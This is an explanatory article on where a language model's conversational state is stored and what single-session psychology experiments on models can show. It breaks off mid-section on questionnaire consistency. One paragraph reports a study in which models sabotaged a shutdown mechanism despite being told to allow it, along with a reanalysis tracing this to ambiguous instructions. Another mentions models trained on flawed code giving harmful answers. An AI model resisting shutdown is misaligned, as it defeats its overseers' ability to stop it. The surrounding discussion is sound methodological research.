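# What single-conversation experiments on language models can show about persistence and internal states

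## Where the state of a conversation is stored

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a passage. The software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the passage and repeats. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let people exchange messages with such a model. Researchers experiment on the models much as psychologists experiment on people. They induce a mood, assign a persona or argue for a false belief, then measure what changed. Many of these experiments fit inside one conversation, or session, which begins with an empty transcript and ends with the last message.

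Researchers often draw conclusions about "the model", but whether one session can support such a conclusion depends first on where the change is stored. A change stored only in the conversation's text ends when that text is removed, whereas changing the model's weights affects everyone's conversations. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026), an audit of forty-three studies, uses "state" for any change in how a machine responds, whether or not it resembles a mental state. This definition lets researchers ask how long a state lasts without first settling whether the machine feels anything.

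### How a model produces a reply

Two things fix the probabilities. The weights are the numbers that training set inside the model. They stay the same while the model replies, and all sessions share them. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces a reply: the developer's instructions, the earlier turns, any notes that software has inserted. If y is the reply, then

$$y \sim p(y \mid \text{weights}, \text{context})$$

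where the sign ∼ means "is a random draw from". Since the reply comes one token at a time, its probability is a product. Writing w for the weights and c for the context,

$$p(y \mid w, c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid w, c, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each sampled token becomes part of the text that the next token depends on. If a reply happens to open with "Unfortunately" when "Sure" was nearly as likely, that opening shapes the rest of the reply and possibly the rest of the conversation.

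The same weights and the same context can therefore give different replies, which is why Schulz and Scheuber compare repeated runs rather than single replies. Developers could once reduce the variation by lowering the "temperature", a setting that makes likely tokens even likelier, but that option is mostly gone from the leading hosted models. The newest Claude models return an error for any non-default temperature, according to *Thinking*, Anthropic's reference page on model reasoning. *Using GPT-6*, from OpenAI, tells developers moving to that model to remove the setting whenever reasoning is on. In DeepSeek's reasoning mode the setting has no effect, according to the company's *Thinking Mode*. Experimenters who want to know the distribution of replies have to sample many times.

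The formula fails only when experimenters with access to a model's internals alter the values it computes while it runs, because the reply then also depends on the alteration.

### The transcript

In the formula, earlier replies affect the next one only through the context. In a chat, software feeds the accumulated transcript back to the model at every turn. OpenAI calls each text-generation request "independent and stateless", and DeepSeek's *Multi-round Conversation* tells developers to send the whole history with every request, because the server keeps no record of it. Suppose a user writes that her name is Priya and, two messages later, asks what her name is. The request with her question also includes her first message and everything since. If a developer deletes the first message and any reply that repeats the name, the model can only guess her name.

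OpenAI can also store the history, so that a developer sends only an identifier and the new message. The earlier text is still part of the model's input, and OpenAI bills it as input.

The context has a maximum size, called the context window, which is one million tokens on many current Claude models. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory" and notes that chat applications can manage it on a first-in, first-out basis, removing the oldest turns first. Alternatively, the software can replace earlier turns with a summary, which is called compaction. In both cases, a message still visible on the user's screen may no longer be in the context. In a very long session, the story that induced a mood at turn 3 can be gone from the context by turn 300, even though nobody has opened a new chat.

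### An inventory of storage places

In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) examined which parts of a deployed assistant could hold a secret number for the length of a game. Their list is more widely useful if we also ask whether the contents of each part carry over from turn to turn and from session to session.

| Place | Physical home | How long it lasts | From turn to turn | From session to session |
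|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Accelerator memory, shared by all users | Until the next model release | Yes, unchanged | Yes, unchanged |
| Transcript | Provider's server and user's device | The conversation | Yes, as re-fed text | Only if someone inserts it again |
| Key-value cache | Memory of the graphics processor | One request, sometimes longer for repeated text | Only as saved computation | Only as saved computation |
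| Hidden reasoning | Key-value cache during the turn, then the stored history if kept | One turn or the whole conversation, depending on the model | Depends on model and settings | No |
| Memory notes | Server database | Across chats | Yes, as inserted text | Yes, as inserted text |

Every session runs on the same weights until the next model release, and no conversation can write to them. If a user spends three hours persuading a model that the moon landing was a hoax, the weights are the same at the end as at the start. Only further training changes them. A developer could put the transcript into the training data of a later model, but that would not affect the next chat an experimenter opens the same afternoon. OpenAI states that it does not train on data sent through its developer interface without explicit consent.

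### The key-value cache

Large language models process text in a stack of layers. At each layer, every token gets two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token's own list, the query, with the keys of the tokens before it, and takes a weighted average of their values:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} \propto \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)$$

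Here q, k and v are query, key and value, d is the length of the key, and the weights α sum to one. Attention lets a word on page nine depend on a word on page one. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when new tokens arrive, so the software stores them instead of computing them again. This store, called the key-value cache, takes up over 30% of the memory of an A100, a common data-centre chip, according to Kocakir and Ugurdag.

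A cache that grows with the conversation looks like a promising home for private thoughts. Kocakir and Ugurdag show why it adds nothing to what the tokens already fix. The key and value at position i are a deterministic function of the weights and of tokens 1 to i:

$$(k_i, v_i) = g(\text{weights}, x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

The only random step in the computation is the software's draw of each token, and the drawn token becomes part of the text. An engineer could therefore delete the cache in the middle of a conversation, rebuild it from the tokens and get the same values, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Providers rely on this when they reuse a stored cache for requests that begin with exactly the same text, which changes the cost of those tokens but not the context.

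A model has internal states in addition to the text of the conversation. A list of chess moves determines whether White can force mate, but somebody still has to work that out. Similarly, the cache stores results that the model has computed from the text. While a model reads a story, the values inside its layers may represent that the narrator is lying, even though this is never stated in the text. Anyone with the weights and the tokens could compute those values, but a reader with only the transcript does not have them, which is why researchers measure inside the model.

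The chess comparison also limits Kocakir and Ugurdag's conclusion that if a model "decides" on a number without writing it down, the decision leaves no trace in the hardware. This is right for a random choice, because the only randomness in the system is in picking tokens. It doesn't cover a preference determined by the text. If a particular request makes the model favour one number, the computed values could represent that preference at every later turn, and a second copy of the model given the same tokens would have the same preference. Whether models have such preferences has to be tested by experiment, for example with games that involve a hidden number.

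Any state of this kind still depends on the text. It disappears when the text leaves the context, and running the same tokens through the same weights recreates it, even on another machine a month later.

### Hidden reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning consists of tokens, like the rest of the context, but the user often sees only a summary of it or nothing. Whether it is kept after the turn depends on the provider, the model and sometimes the developer's settings, and practice changed during 2026.

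Models commonly used to discard their reasoning between turns. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the time of GPT-5.5, describes the visible input and output carrying over to the next turn without the reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, GPT-5.6 models keep the available reasoning from all turns by default, but developers can set them to keep only the current turn's, as earlier models do. GPT-6 also supports keeping reasoning from all turns. Anthropic's Opus models from 4.5 on, Sonnet models from 4.6 on, Haiku 5.5, and all Fable and Mythos models keep reasoning from earlier turns by default, while its older models keep only the current turn's.

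Other developers have different rules for keeping reasoning. DeepSeek's V4 models drop the reasoning from a turn in which the model answered directly, but if the model called a tool, such as a web search, that turn's reasoning must be sent back in all later turns. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, follow a similar pattern. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, reasoning is kept during a chain of tool calls and dropped once the model has given a final answer. For Kimi K3, Moonshot AI asks developers to send back the complete earlier message, including the reasoning. Google's interface can return an encrypted version of the reasoning, and Google tells developers in *Thought Signatures* to pass it back exactly as received.

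These settings can change results a great deal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol playing puzzle games whose rules it had to infer. In the benchmark's official set-up, the software discarded the model's reasoning after each move and cut off the oldest messages once the history grew too long. The model scored 13.3%. With reasoning retained and compaction in place of the cut-off, it scored 38.3%. OpenAI changed both settings at once, so the gap does not measure the effect of retaining reasoning alone. The weights were the same throughout, so each score measures the model together with a way of managing its context.

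Reasoning that is kept in the context may be unreadable to the experimenter. Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning of its Claude models. Developers get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, and in both cases an encrypted copy of the reasoning to send back. The experimenter's transcript is then shorter than the context that produced the replies. For example, a model can write "the user seems upset, keep it light" in its reasoning at turn 2 and still have that sentence in its context at turn 10, while the experimenter sees only ten cheerful messages.

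An obvious experiment is to change one earlier message, leave the rest of the conversation alone and compare the next reply. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, such a request now fails if it includes reasoning that came after the edited message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that this protects against people who copy a model's abilities by extracting its reasoning. The request succeeds if the developer chooses to have the affected reasoning removed, but the edited conversation then differs from the original in both the changed message and the missing reasoning. Removing the earlier reasoning from both versions makes the comparison fair again, but it means studying the model in a condition that ordinary users seldom meet.

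### Memory features

A memory feature is software that stores text from one session and inserts it into the context of later ones. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, describe the common design. If a user mentions being vegetarian, the software saves a short note to that effect. ChatGPT can save such notes at each turn, and Claude does so at the end of a session. When the user opens a new chat, the software places the notes among the instructions at the top, before the user's first question. With M for the set of notes and q for the question, the simplest version is

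$$y \sim p(y \mid \text{weights}, [M \,\|\, q])$$

where ‖ means that one text follows the other. This is the earlier formula with a longer context. Some systems insert every note and others retrieve only those that seem relevant, but in neither case has the model itself changed. Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, calls the arrangement external storage plus re-injection.

In a new chat, a model may still have access to information from earlier conversations. Kocakir and Ugurdag opened a new chat for each of their five games with ChatGPT Voice but left the memory feature on, and they acknowledge that the model could in principle have drawn on earlier games in later ones. Programs that act over many steps raise the same problem when they keep a file of notes and read it each time they start. Developers can also create the problem by accident, because OpenAI lets them save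 a conversation and continue it on another device or in another job.

### Fresh starts, in-context states and lasting states

A session is one conversation from an empty transcript to its end. Someone who asks for help with a cover letter, revises it over six messages and closes the window has had one session.

A fresh start is a new session that carries over no earlier turns, retained reasoning or memory notes. If a user switches memory off, opens a new chat and writes "make the second paragraph shorter", the model has no second paragraph to work on. Schulz and Scheuber use fresh starts to distinguish what is stored in the context from what is stored in the weights, because a fresh start removes the earlier context but leaves the weights unchanged.

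An in-context state is a change in how the model responds that lasts only while the text that caused it is in the context. For example, a model asked to answer in the voice of a pirate will do so for the rest of the chat but write ordinary prose in the next one. Schulz and Scheuber also classify as an in-context state the result of an experiment in which GPT-4 scored in the high-anxiety range on a clinical questionnaire when the questions followed a story about a traumatic event. The model's weights did not change during the experiment.

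A lasting state carries over into new conversations because it is stored in the model's weights. For example, if a company trains a model further on its own customer-service replies, the model will sign off with the company's phrase in every new chat without being instructed to. Schulz and Scheuber's examples include models that researchers trained further on flawed computer code.

Memory notes can make an in-context state look lasting. For example, an assistant might suggest meatless recipes in every new chat for a year because a saved note is added to the context each time. Deleting the note would end the preference, and the note doesn't affect other users' chats with the same model.

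## Deciding which claim the experiment is meant to support

How much evidence a study needs depends on the claim it is meant to support. *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025) reports an anxiety experiment on GPT-4. The experiment is a useful example because its design is simple and its result can support several conclusions of very different strength.

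### The anxiety experiment

The researchers used the state scale of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, a questionnaire about how anxious a person feels at the moment. It has twenty items, such as "I am tense". GPT-4 rated each item from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("very much so"), so totals run from 20 to 80. In people, 20 to 37 counts as no or low anxiety, 38 to 44 as moderate and 45 to 80 as high.

At baseline, GPT-4 received only the instructions and an item. In the trauma condition, a first-person story of about 300 words came before the item. The five stories described a car accident, an ambush, a natural disaster, an attack by a stranger and a military scene. In the relaxation condition, one of five mindfulness exercises followed the story.

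| Condition | Mean total | Range of means |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30.8 | – |
| Trauma story | 67.8 | 61.6 (accident) to 77.2 (military) |
| Trauma story, then relaxation text | 44.4 | 35.6 (an exercise GPT wrote for chatbots) to 54 (a winter scene) |

The twenty-five relaxation scores printed in the paper average 45.3, slightly more than the reported 44.4. The effect of the exercises also varied a lot between stories. After the military story, they lowered the mean only to 61.6, the same as the mean after the accident story with no exercise.

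Ben-Zion and colleagues sent each questionnaire item in a separate request that began with the same story. A total of 67 is therefore the sum of answers from twenty separate sessions. GPT-4 answered each item without its previous answers in context, so no mood could build up over the questionnaire. In the relaxation condition, the researchers sent the story and the exercise together, with no GPT-4 response in between.

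As controls, the researchers replaced the trauma story with a text about two-chamber legislatures, and the relaxation exercise with part of a vacuum cleaner manual. The legislature text produced lower scores than any of the trauma stories, and the manual reduced scores less than any of the exercises did.

"Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models" uses "state anxiety" as a metaphor for GPT-4's answers on a human questionnaire and says that language models cannot experience emotions in a human way. But it also says that emotional text harms GPT-4 and makes its "anxiety state" fluctuate, and it proposes relaxation texts as a way to manage "negative emotional states" in language models. The questionnaire answers are enough to support the metaphor, but showing that GPT-4 has a state that produces those answers, fluctuates and needs managing would take more evidence.

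### Five claims

In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) makes stating the type and scope of the claim the first step of a study, before choosing a questionnaire. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) uses the output "I am anxious" to show why. A researcher who uses a language model to label text has to show that the labels are accurate, while one who thinks the model can explain human anxiety needs evidence about the processes that produced the sentence. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) similarly ask for different evidence for claims about behaviour, its practical impact and its causes inside the model.

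These schemes sort claims mainly by what is claimed about the model. Researchers studying persistence also have to specify which conversations their claims cover.

| Claim | What it would mean for GPT-4 | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This text changed the replies here | The ambush story raised this total | The same items without the story, or after a neutral text of the same length |
| The text does so reliably | Anyone who repeats the test will find a similar rise | Many independent runs with the story and many without |
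| The behaviour recurs in other conversations | Upsetting messages from ordinary users also lead to anxious answers | New sessions with other wordings, tasks and lengths |
| The effect carries over to later conversations | Today's story raises tomorrow's score | Later sessions that follow the story and later sessions that follow a neutral text, with neither text in the later context |
| An internal state explains the behaviour | Something inside GPT-4 that works like anxiety produces the scores | Measurements and interventions inside the model, on which rival explanations predict different results |

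The evidence that the trauma stories changed the replies is strong. The mean rose by 37 points, and all twenty-five totals after a story lay between 58 and 79. The relaxation result is harder to interpret. To show that the exercise relieved something the story had caused, the study would also need a condition with the exercise and no story, which Ben-Zion and colleagues did not run. Schulz and Scheuber point out that in a later study of the same kind, by Wekenborg and colleagues, a mindfulness text lowered the ratings by more than half even in models in which no emotion had been induced. Such a text may therefore lower scores without relieving anything.

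There is also decent evidence that the effect is reliable. Ben-Zion and colleagues ran each trauma story five times with the answer options in random order. Schulz and Scheuber later repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. In all four models, scores rose after the trauma stories and fell after the relaxation texts. They did not find the smaller fall that the original study had found after the vacuum cleaner manual.

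The study provides much less evidence about other conversations. People rarely send a chatbot a single story followed by a single questionnaire item. Someone who describes a car accident over forty messages while asking for help with an insurance form gives the model a very different context. Ben-Zion and colleagues leave longer exchanges to future research.

The researchers did not test for carry-over. In the trauma and relaxation conditions, they included the story again with every item, so none of the scores measure how the model responds once the story is gone.

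Evidence about behaviour can be solid while the explanation is wrong. Gupta and colleagues discuss a study by Schlatter and colleagues, who examined as self-preservation some models' sabotage of a shutdown mechanism even when told to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and to the models' incentive to finish the task. The sabotage did occur, but the reason was probably more ordinary. GPT-4's high scores also have an ordinary explanation, since a model trained on human writing continues a trauma story the way people would. For claims about mechanism, Lin asks for interventions, such as disabling part of the model and checking whether the behaviour stops.

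Claims about internal states and claims about carry-over need separate evidence. GPT-4 could have some anxiety-like state while the story is in its context and lose it completely afterwards. A memory feature could also save the note "user was in an ambush" and raise scores for months without any such state.

### Why one session cannot tell changed weights from changed context

Suppose a researcher gives a model a trauma story, then asks it a series of questions in the same session, and the replies sound anxious. On the context account, the weights are unchanged, and the replies are anxious because the story is in the context. On the weight account, reading the story changed the weights, and the story's presence in the context no longer matters. Both accounts can predict the same replies throughout the session, even though only the weight account implies that the change will last.

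To see why, let c be the story and let h_t be the conversation after it, up to and including question t. The original weights are w₀. On the context account, reply t is a draw from p(y_t | w₀, [c ‖ h_t]). On the weight account it is a draw from p(y_t | w_t, h_t), where w_t are the changed weights. Suppose the changed weights give the same probabilities as the story did. Then

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid w_0, [c \,\|\, h_t]) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid w_t, h_t)$$

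The left side is the probability of the whole set of replies on the context account, and the right side is its probability on the weight account. Their ratio is 1, so by Bayes' theorem a researcher who thought the context account 99 times as likely before the session should still think so after it. Ten thousand replies are no more informative than ten, because each reply multiplies the odds by 1. Repeating the session a thousand times doesn't help either. Any statistical rule that detects a change of weights will report one just as often when only the context has changed.

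The argument works only if such weights exist. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show how to find them for one layer of a model. After the attention step, the layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights W. Call the list a when the story is absent and a_c when it is present. We want new weights that turn a into what the old weights would make of a_c. These will do:

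$$W' = W + \frac{W(a_c - a)\,a^{\top}}{\|a\|^2}$$

Multiplying W′ by a gives Wa + W(a_c − a), which equals Wa_c. For example, using single numbers instead of lists, let W = 2, a = 3 and a_c = 5. The original layer with the story gives 2 × 5 = 10. The new weight is 2 + (2 × 2 × 3)/9 = 10/3, and without the story it gives 10/3 × 3 = 10.

*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to models with many layers and to the designs behind Gemma, Llama and other current models. Its method corrects the layers in turn, so that each one outputs exactly what it would have output with the context present. The proof requires some values inside the model to be nonzero, because the formulas divide by them.

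They also tried the method on Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, with a prompt asking for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. At 32-bit precision, the altered model without the prompt chose the same tokens as the original model with it. At 16-bit precision, 87.5% of the tokens matched, and all of them did after the researchers switched to a formula less sensitive to rounding.

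These new weights fit only one token. If the next token has a = 4 and a_c = 5, the original layer still gives 10, but the new weight gives 10/3 × 4, or about 13.3. Goldwaser and colleagues therefore compute new weights before every token, which is why the weights in the proof carry the subscript t. Dherin and colleagues stress that the hardware never carries out this update. That is a good reason to favour the context account, but it comes from knowledge of how the software works, since the replies would look the same under either account.

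Training can also produce a single fixed set of weights that comes close. Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Baking*, took a prompt u that told a model to be always sad and searched for weights w_u that would make the model behave that way without the prompt. They minimised

$$D_{KL}\big(P_{w}(\cdot \mid u) \,\|\, P_{w_u}(\cdot)\big)$$

which measures how far the unprompted new model is from the prompted old one, and is zero when the two give the same probabilities. Asked for seven words starting with C, the new model listed depressing ones. The researchers also compared how likely the two models found the same pieces of text. The match, measured as r² (1 is perfect), was 0.96 according to the paper's text and 0.98 according to a figure caption. If they stopped the training early, the model was only somewhat sad.

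Developers now train prompted behaviour into a model's weights so that it takes up no room in the context. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the model being trained writes replies without the context, and training moves its probabilities towards those of a model that has the context. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines success as a model behaving as if a text "were provided in context". An engineer can therefore deliberately make two models that look alike in a session, one with a prompt and the other with changed weights.

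To tell the accounts apart, a researcher has to change the context. If the researcher removes the story and restarts the questionnaire, the context account predicts a score near GPT-4's baseline of 30.8, while the weight account predicts one near 67.8. Restoring the context can also distinguish a prompted model from a trained one. Bhargava and colleagues often got a stronger effect when they gave the trained model its old prompt again. In most of the settings tested in *When Context Returns* (2026), however, restoring the context made a trained model less accurate, and sometimes the model missed questions it had answered correctly without the context. Training had matched the replies only for the case where the context was missing.

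### What an empty context rules out

The same formula gives a much stronger result about the next session. Suppose the weights stay fixed, no memory feature is running, and today's context contains only today's question q. Let H be everything that happened in yesterday's session. Then

$$P(y \mid w, q, H) = p(y \mid w, q)$$

H has no effect on the right-hand side, because the software runs the model on only the weights and the context. The second reply depends on the weights and today's first exchange, the third on the weights and today's first two exchanges, and so on. So the distribution of the whole session is the same whether yesterday's user described an ambush or asked for a soup recipe.

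Carry-over is impossible under these conditions, and no experiment is needed to show it. If someone finds a reliable difference across a thousand pairs of sessions, one of the conditions must have failed. Perhaps a memory note reached the second session, or the provider replaced the model overnight. People can also carry something over, as when a user who is still upset about yesterday's conversation opens today's with a different message, which changes q.

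Anxious replies can still recur from day to day, because the distribution p(y | w, q) stays the same and can give them a high probability. If a model answers a certain question gloomily 30% of the time, we would expect about six gloomy answers in twenty independent sessions. When a user gets one on Monday and another on Thursday, both come from the same weights, and Thursday's would have been just as likely without Monday's session. The user might mistakenly conclude that the model has been in a bad mood all week.

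Monday's answer is still informative. It is like drawing a red ball from a bag, putting it back and shaking the bag. The first draw doesn't affect the second, but it is evidence that the bag contains red balls. Estimating how many would take more draws. Likewise, anyone who sends GPT-4 the ambush story will probably get high anxiety scores, but the earlier experiment by Ben-Zion and colleagues won't have caused them.

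### The cause criterion

Schulz and Scheuber ask when a state induced in a machine can tell us something about a psychiatric process in people. Their cause criterion covers the first part of that question, which is whether something changed and whether the machine's history caused the change. It consists of a comparison with an untreated copy, a judgement about what kind of thing changed, and a record of how long the change lasts.

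Researchers can compare a trained model with an identical copy that did not receive the text or training that was supposed to cause the change. They run both versions many times under the same conditions. Any reliable difference must come from that text or training, because the two versions differ in nothing else. Doctors can compare an accident patient with the general population or with the patient's earlier condition, but not with a duplicate who never had the accident. In the anxiety study, the baseline condition serves as the untreated copy.

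This comparison doesn't show which part of the history mattered. GPT-4's scores might have gone up after any 300 words of prose, and the legislature text helps to rule that out. The problem is worse for states that come from training. Models trained on flawed code sometimes give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and comparing them with a copy that lacks that training shows that the training was responsible. But Gupta and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on harmless material about unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. With crude but harmless toilet-related material, the figure was 4.52%. Researchers therefore need a second copy, trained on equally unusual but harmless data, to show that some of the effect comes from unusual training data in general.

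The next part separates abilities from dispositions. An ability is what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, and a disposition is what it does when its abilities are intact. A chatbot that can no longer add two numbers after a sad story has lost an ability, while the disposition has changed if it can still add but now turns down every gamble. A questionnaire total can go up in both cases, so Schulz and Scheuber want a test to tell them apart. In Ben-Zion's study, such a test could give GPT-4 arithmetic problems and risky choices after each story.

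For duration, researchers record whether the change survives a fresh start, though the criterion does not require it to. A study fully meets the criterion if it uses an identical copy for comparison, establishes an ability or a disposition, and reports how long the change lasted. A study partly meets the criterion if it uses an identical copy but reports only scores, or if it tests an ability or a disposition against something other than an identical copy. By this rule, Ben-Zion's study would partly meet the criterion.

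Schulz and Scheuber use a case from psychiatry to explain the role of duration. In 1958 Connell described 42 patients who had taken amphetamine and whose psychosis looked exactly like paranoid schizophrenia. According to the review *Amphetamine-induced psychosis* (2012), researchers later induced psychosis in healthy volunteers by raising the dose until symptoms appeared, often after 100 to 300 milligrams, and the symptoms subsided within six days. The volunteers' psychosis was real, but psychiatrists would not say they had schizophrenia, because diagnostic manuals distinguish the two partly by whether symptoms continue after the drug wears off. In the same way, a change in GPT-4's answers can be real and well established even if it ends when the story leaves the context. A change that ends this way cannot support a claim that the model has become different, or that a treatment has altered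 something lasting in it.

The comparison is limited because a drug can leave lasting changes in the brain, but a story cannot leave any in a model whose weights are fixed. In people, how long a drug psychosis will last is uncertain in each case. *A Comparison of Methamphetamine-Induced Psychosis and Schizophrenia* (2018) describes a course that is usually short, but it also cites reports that up to 30% of patients may have symptoms for as long as six months after they stop taking the drug. For a story given to a fixed-weight model, a researcher can determine how long the effect lasts by checking the set-up. Further training does change the weights, so the researcher has to measure how long its effect survives more training.

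### How forty-three studies fared

Schulz and Scheuber applied the criterion to forty-three studies that use psychiatric terms for a machine or induce a comparable state in one. Eleven studies met it fully, twenty-five met it partly, and seven did not test it.

| Field | Studies | Met | Partly met | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion and psychopathology in language models | 25 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
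| AI safety | 11 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Agents that learn by trial and error | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Most of the studies compared the machine with an identical copy. They usually fell short because they recorded only a questionnaire score or some other output, which left open whether an ability or a disposition had changed. The seven studies that did not test the criterion are probably the seven that measured models as they found them, without inducing a state, since the numbers match in each field. If so, every study that tried to change a machine made at least some comparison.

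Agents that learn by trial and error, keeping the moves that earn rewards and never training on text, did best. Researchers who study them tend to measure task performance, which makes a lost ability easy to see. For example, Nikishin and colleagues found that agents that relied too heavily on their earliest experience later learned the rest of their task worse than identical agents trained normally.

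These counts are rough. The search probably missed many studies of AI safety and trial-and-error agents, because researchers in those fields seldom use psychiatric terms. Claude Opus 5.5 rated every study from its full text, and GPT-6 Astra independently rated them all again, but no human coder has checked the ratings. One of the forty-three studies is a preprint by Schulz himself.

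## Measuring inside a conversation without changing the result

In the anxiety experiment, GPT-4 answered each questionnaire item in a separate request. Many researchers instead ask their questions one after another in the same chat, as they would with a person. Every question and answer then becomes context for the next question. Writing w for the weights, c for the text whose effect the researcher wants to measure, and q and r for questions and replies,

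$$r_t \sim p(r \mid w, [c \,\|\, q_1, r_1, \dots, q_{t-1}, r_{t-1} \,\|\, q_t])$$

The reply to the twentieth question depends on c and on the nineteen earlier questions and answers. A model that rated "I am tense" as 3 may rate "I feel nervous" as 3 partly because the transcript already contains a 3. The questionnaire total then mixes the effect of c with that of the questionnaire itself.

In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested how strongly a model's earlier answers can influence its later ones by forging the earlier answers. They gave several models a 120-item personality questionnaire in one conversation. The models chose the middle option, "neither accurate nor inaccurate", only two or three times. They then edited the history so that each model appeared to have chosen the middle option for every previous item. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo chose it 30 to 35 times, and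 Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely. The questions were the same in both versions, so the forged answers alone caused the change. These are old models, and newer ones may copy themselves less.

### The same outcomes, rated three ways

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how it would feel to win or lose money. In each trial, the model was about to pick at random between two shapes, one of which would win or lose it a stated amount. It rated that outcome from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). The trials used twenty amounts between £0.20 and £12, each as a gain and as a loss. The researchers treat the ratings as a description of the models' outputs and do not claim that the models feel anything.

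The study compared three ways of asking models to rate forty outcomes. In the first, each outcome had its own prompt. In the second, called the memory condition, each prompt also contained the model's previous trials and answers. In the third, one prompt asked for all forty ratings. Two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano, went through all three conditions, with thirty simulated participants in each. A simulated participant is an independent series of requests with its own order of trials.

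To summarise the ratings, Marks and Vollberg fitted a curve to the gains and another to the losses:

$$v(x) = \beta x^{\rho} \ \text{ for gains}, \qquad v(x) = -\beta |x|^{\rho} \ \text{ for losses}$$

Here β is the size of the rating for £1, and the exponent ρ describes how fast ratings grow with the amount. If ρ is 1, ten times the money gets ten times the rating. If ρ is between 0 and 1, each extra pound adds less than the one before. If ρ is 0, every amount gets the same rating. A well-known estimate of ρ from people's choices between gambles is 0.88.

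| Exponent ρ | Separate prompts | Earlier ratings in view | All in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, gains | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Kimi K2.5, losses | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 nano, gains | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 nano, losses | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

When Kimi K2.5 rates wins in separate prompts, the curve gives 18.4 for a £1 win (this value is β) and 18.4 × 10^0.20, or about 29, for a £10 win. With earlier ratings in view, the two values are 11 and 40, and with everything listed in one prompt they are 4.6 and 42. The larger win is therefore rated 1.6, 3.6 or 9.1 times as good as the smaller one, depending on how the researcher asked. A researcher who used only separate prompts would report that Kimi K2.5 hardly distinguishes between large and small wins, while one who used only the list would report that its ratings are almost proportional to the money.

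The comparison of gains with losses also depended on the method. With separate prompts, eight of the nine chat models rated a £1 gain more strongly than a £1 loss. People usually give losses more weight when they choose, but they rated the two about equally in a similar rating task. When all the outcomes were in one prompt, the difference between gains and losses reversed in Kimi K2.5 and disappeared at £1 in GPT-5 nano. GPT-5 nano still showed the difference at £1 when it could see its earlier ratings.

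A second study replaced the shapes with a trading app and the pounds with percentage changes in a stock's price. The exponents again rose, from 0.26–0.43 to 0.52–0.68 to 0.98–0.99.

Marks and Vollberg think a model that can see other amounts can compare them and spread its ratings across the scale. The list prompt for the shapes told the models to treat each trial as separate and independent, but the ratings still became almost linear. GPT-5 nano's ratings have a more ordinary explanation, since twenty-five of its thirty simulated participants repeated the amount, rating a £12 win as 12 and a £12 loss as −12. This guarantees an exponent near 1, so the exponent is little evidence of how the model values money.

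The list also changes the format of the reply, since the model gives all the ratings at once. The memory condition keeps the format of the separate prompts, so it is better evidence that earlier ratings affect later ones. However, it makes the prompts longer, and no condition included an equally long but irrelevant history. The earlier trials were also pasted into a single message under a heading, whereas a real chat would have separate turns.

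Runs in the memory condition differed widely, which the averages don't show. Some simulated participants gave almost linear ratings, while others jumped to a high rating at the smallest amounts and stayed there. For Kimi K2.5, the 95% interval for the gain–loss difference ran from 2.81 to 3.37 with separate prompts and from −3.78 to 0.56 with earlier ratings visible. The second interval is almost eight times as wide, though it is also based on half as many ratings. Early answers may have set a standard for later ones, since a run that happens to rate a £2 win at 40 has little room left to rate a £12 win higher.

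Conversation history affected choices too. When Kimi K2.5 chose between a gamble and a sure amount in separate prompts, it took 94.3% of the gambles worth more on average than the sure amount and 10.0% of those worth less. When it could see its earlier ratings and choices, it took 73.9% and 26.1%. In the trading study, Marks and Vollberg left earlier choices out of the history so that a model could not settle into a habit of gambling.

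None of the three methods gives the model's "true" rating. Separate prompts are the right choice for measuring the effect of one text on one answer. To measure how a model rates things halfway through a chat, a researcher needs to keep the history and report it as part of the conditions.

### Does history make answers more consistent?

Two studies of personality questionnaires seem to have opposite results. Sandhan and colleagues changed their questionnaire in several ways, such as rewording the answer options or paraphrasing the items. They ran it three times under each change and counted the items that got the same score in all three runs. With reworded options, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same score all three times on 11.7% of items when each question came alone, and on 70.0% when the conversation history was in context. They conclude that history generally improves consistency.

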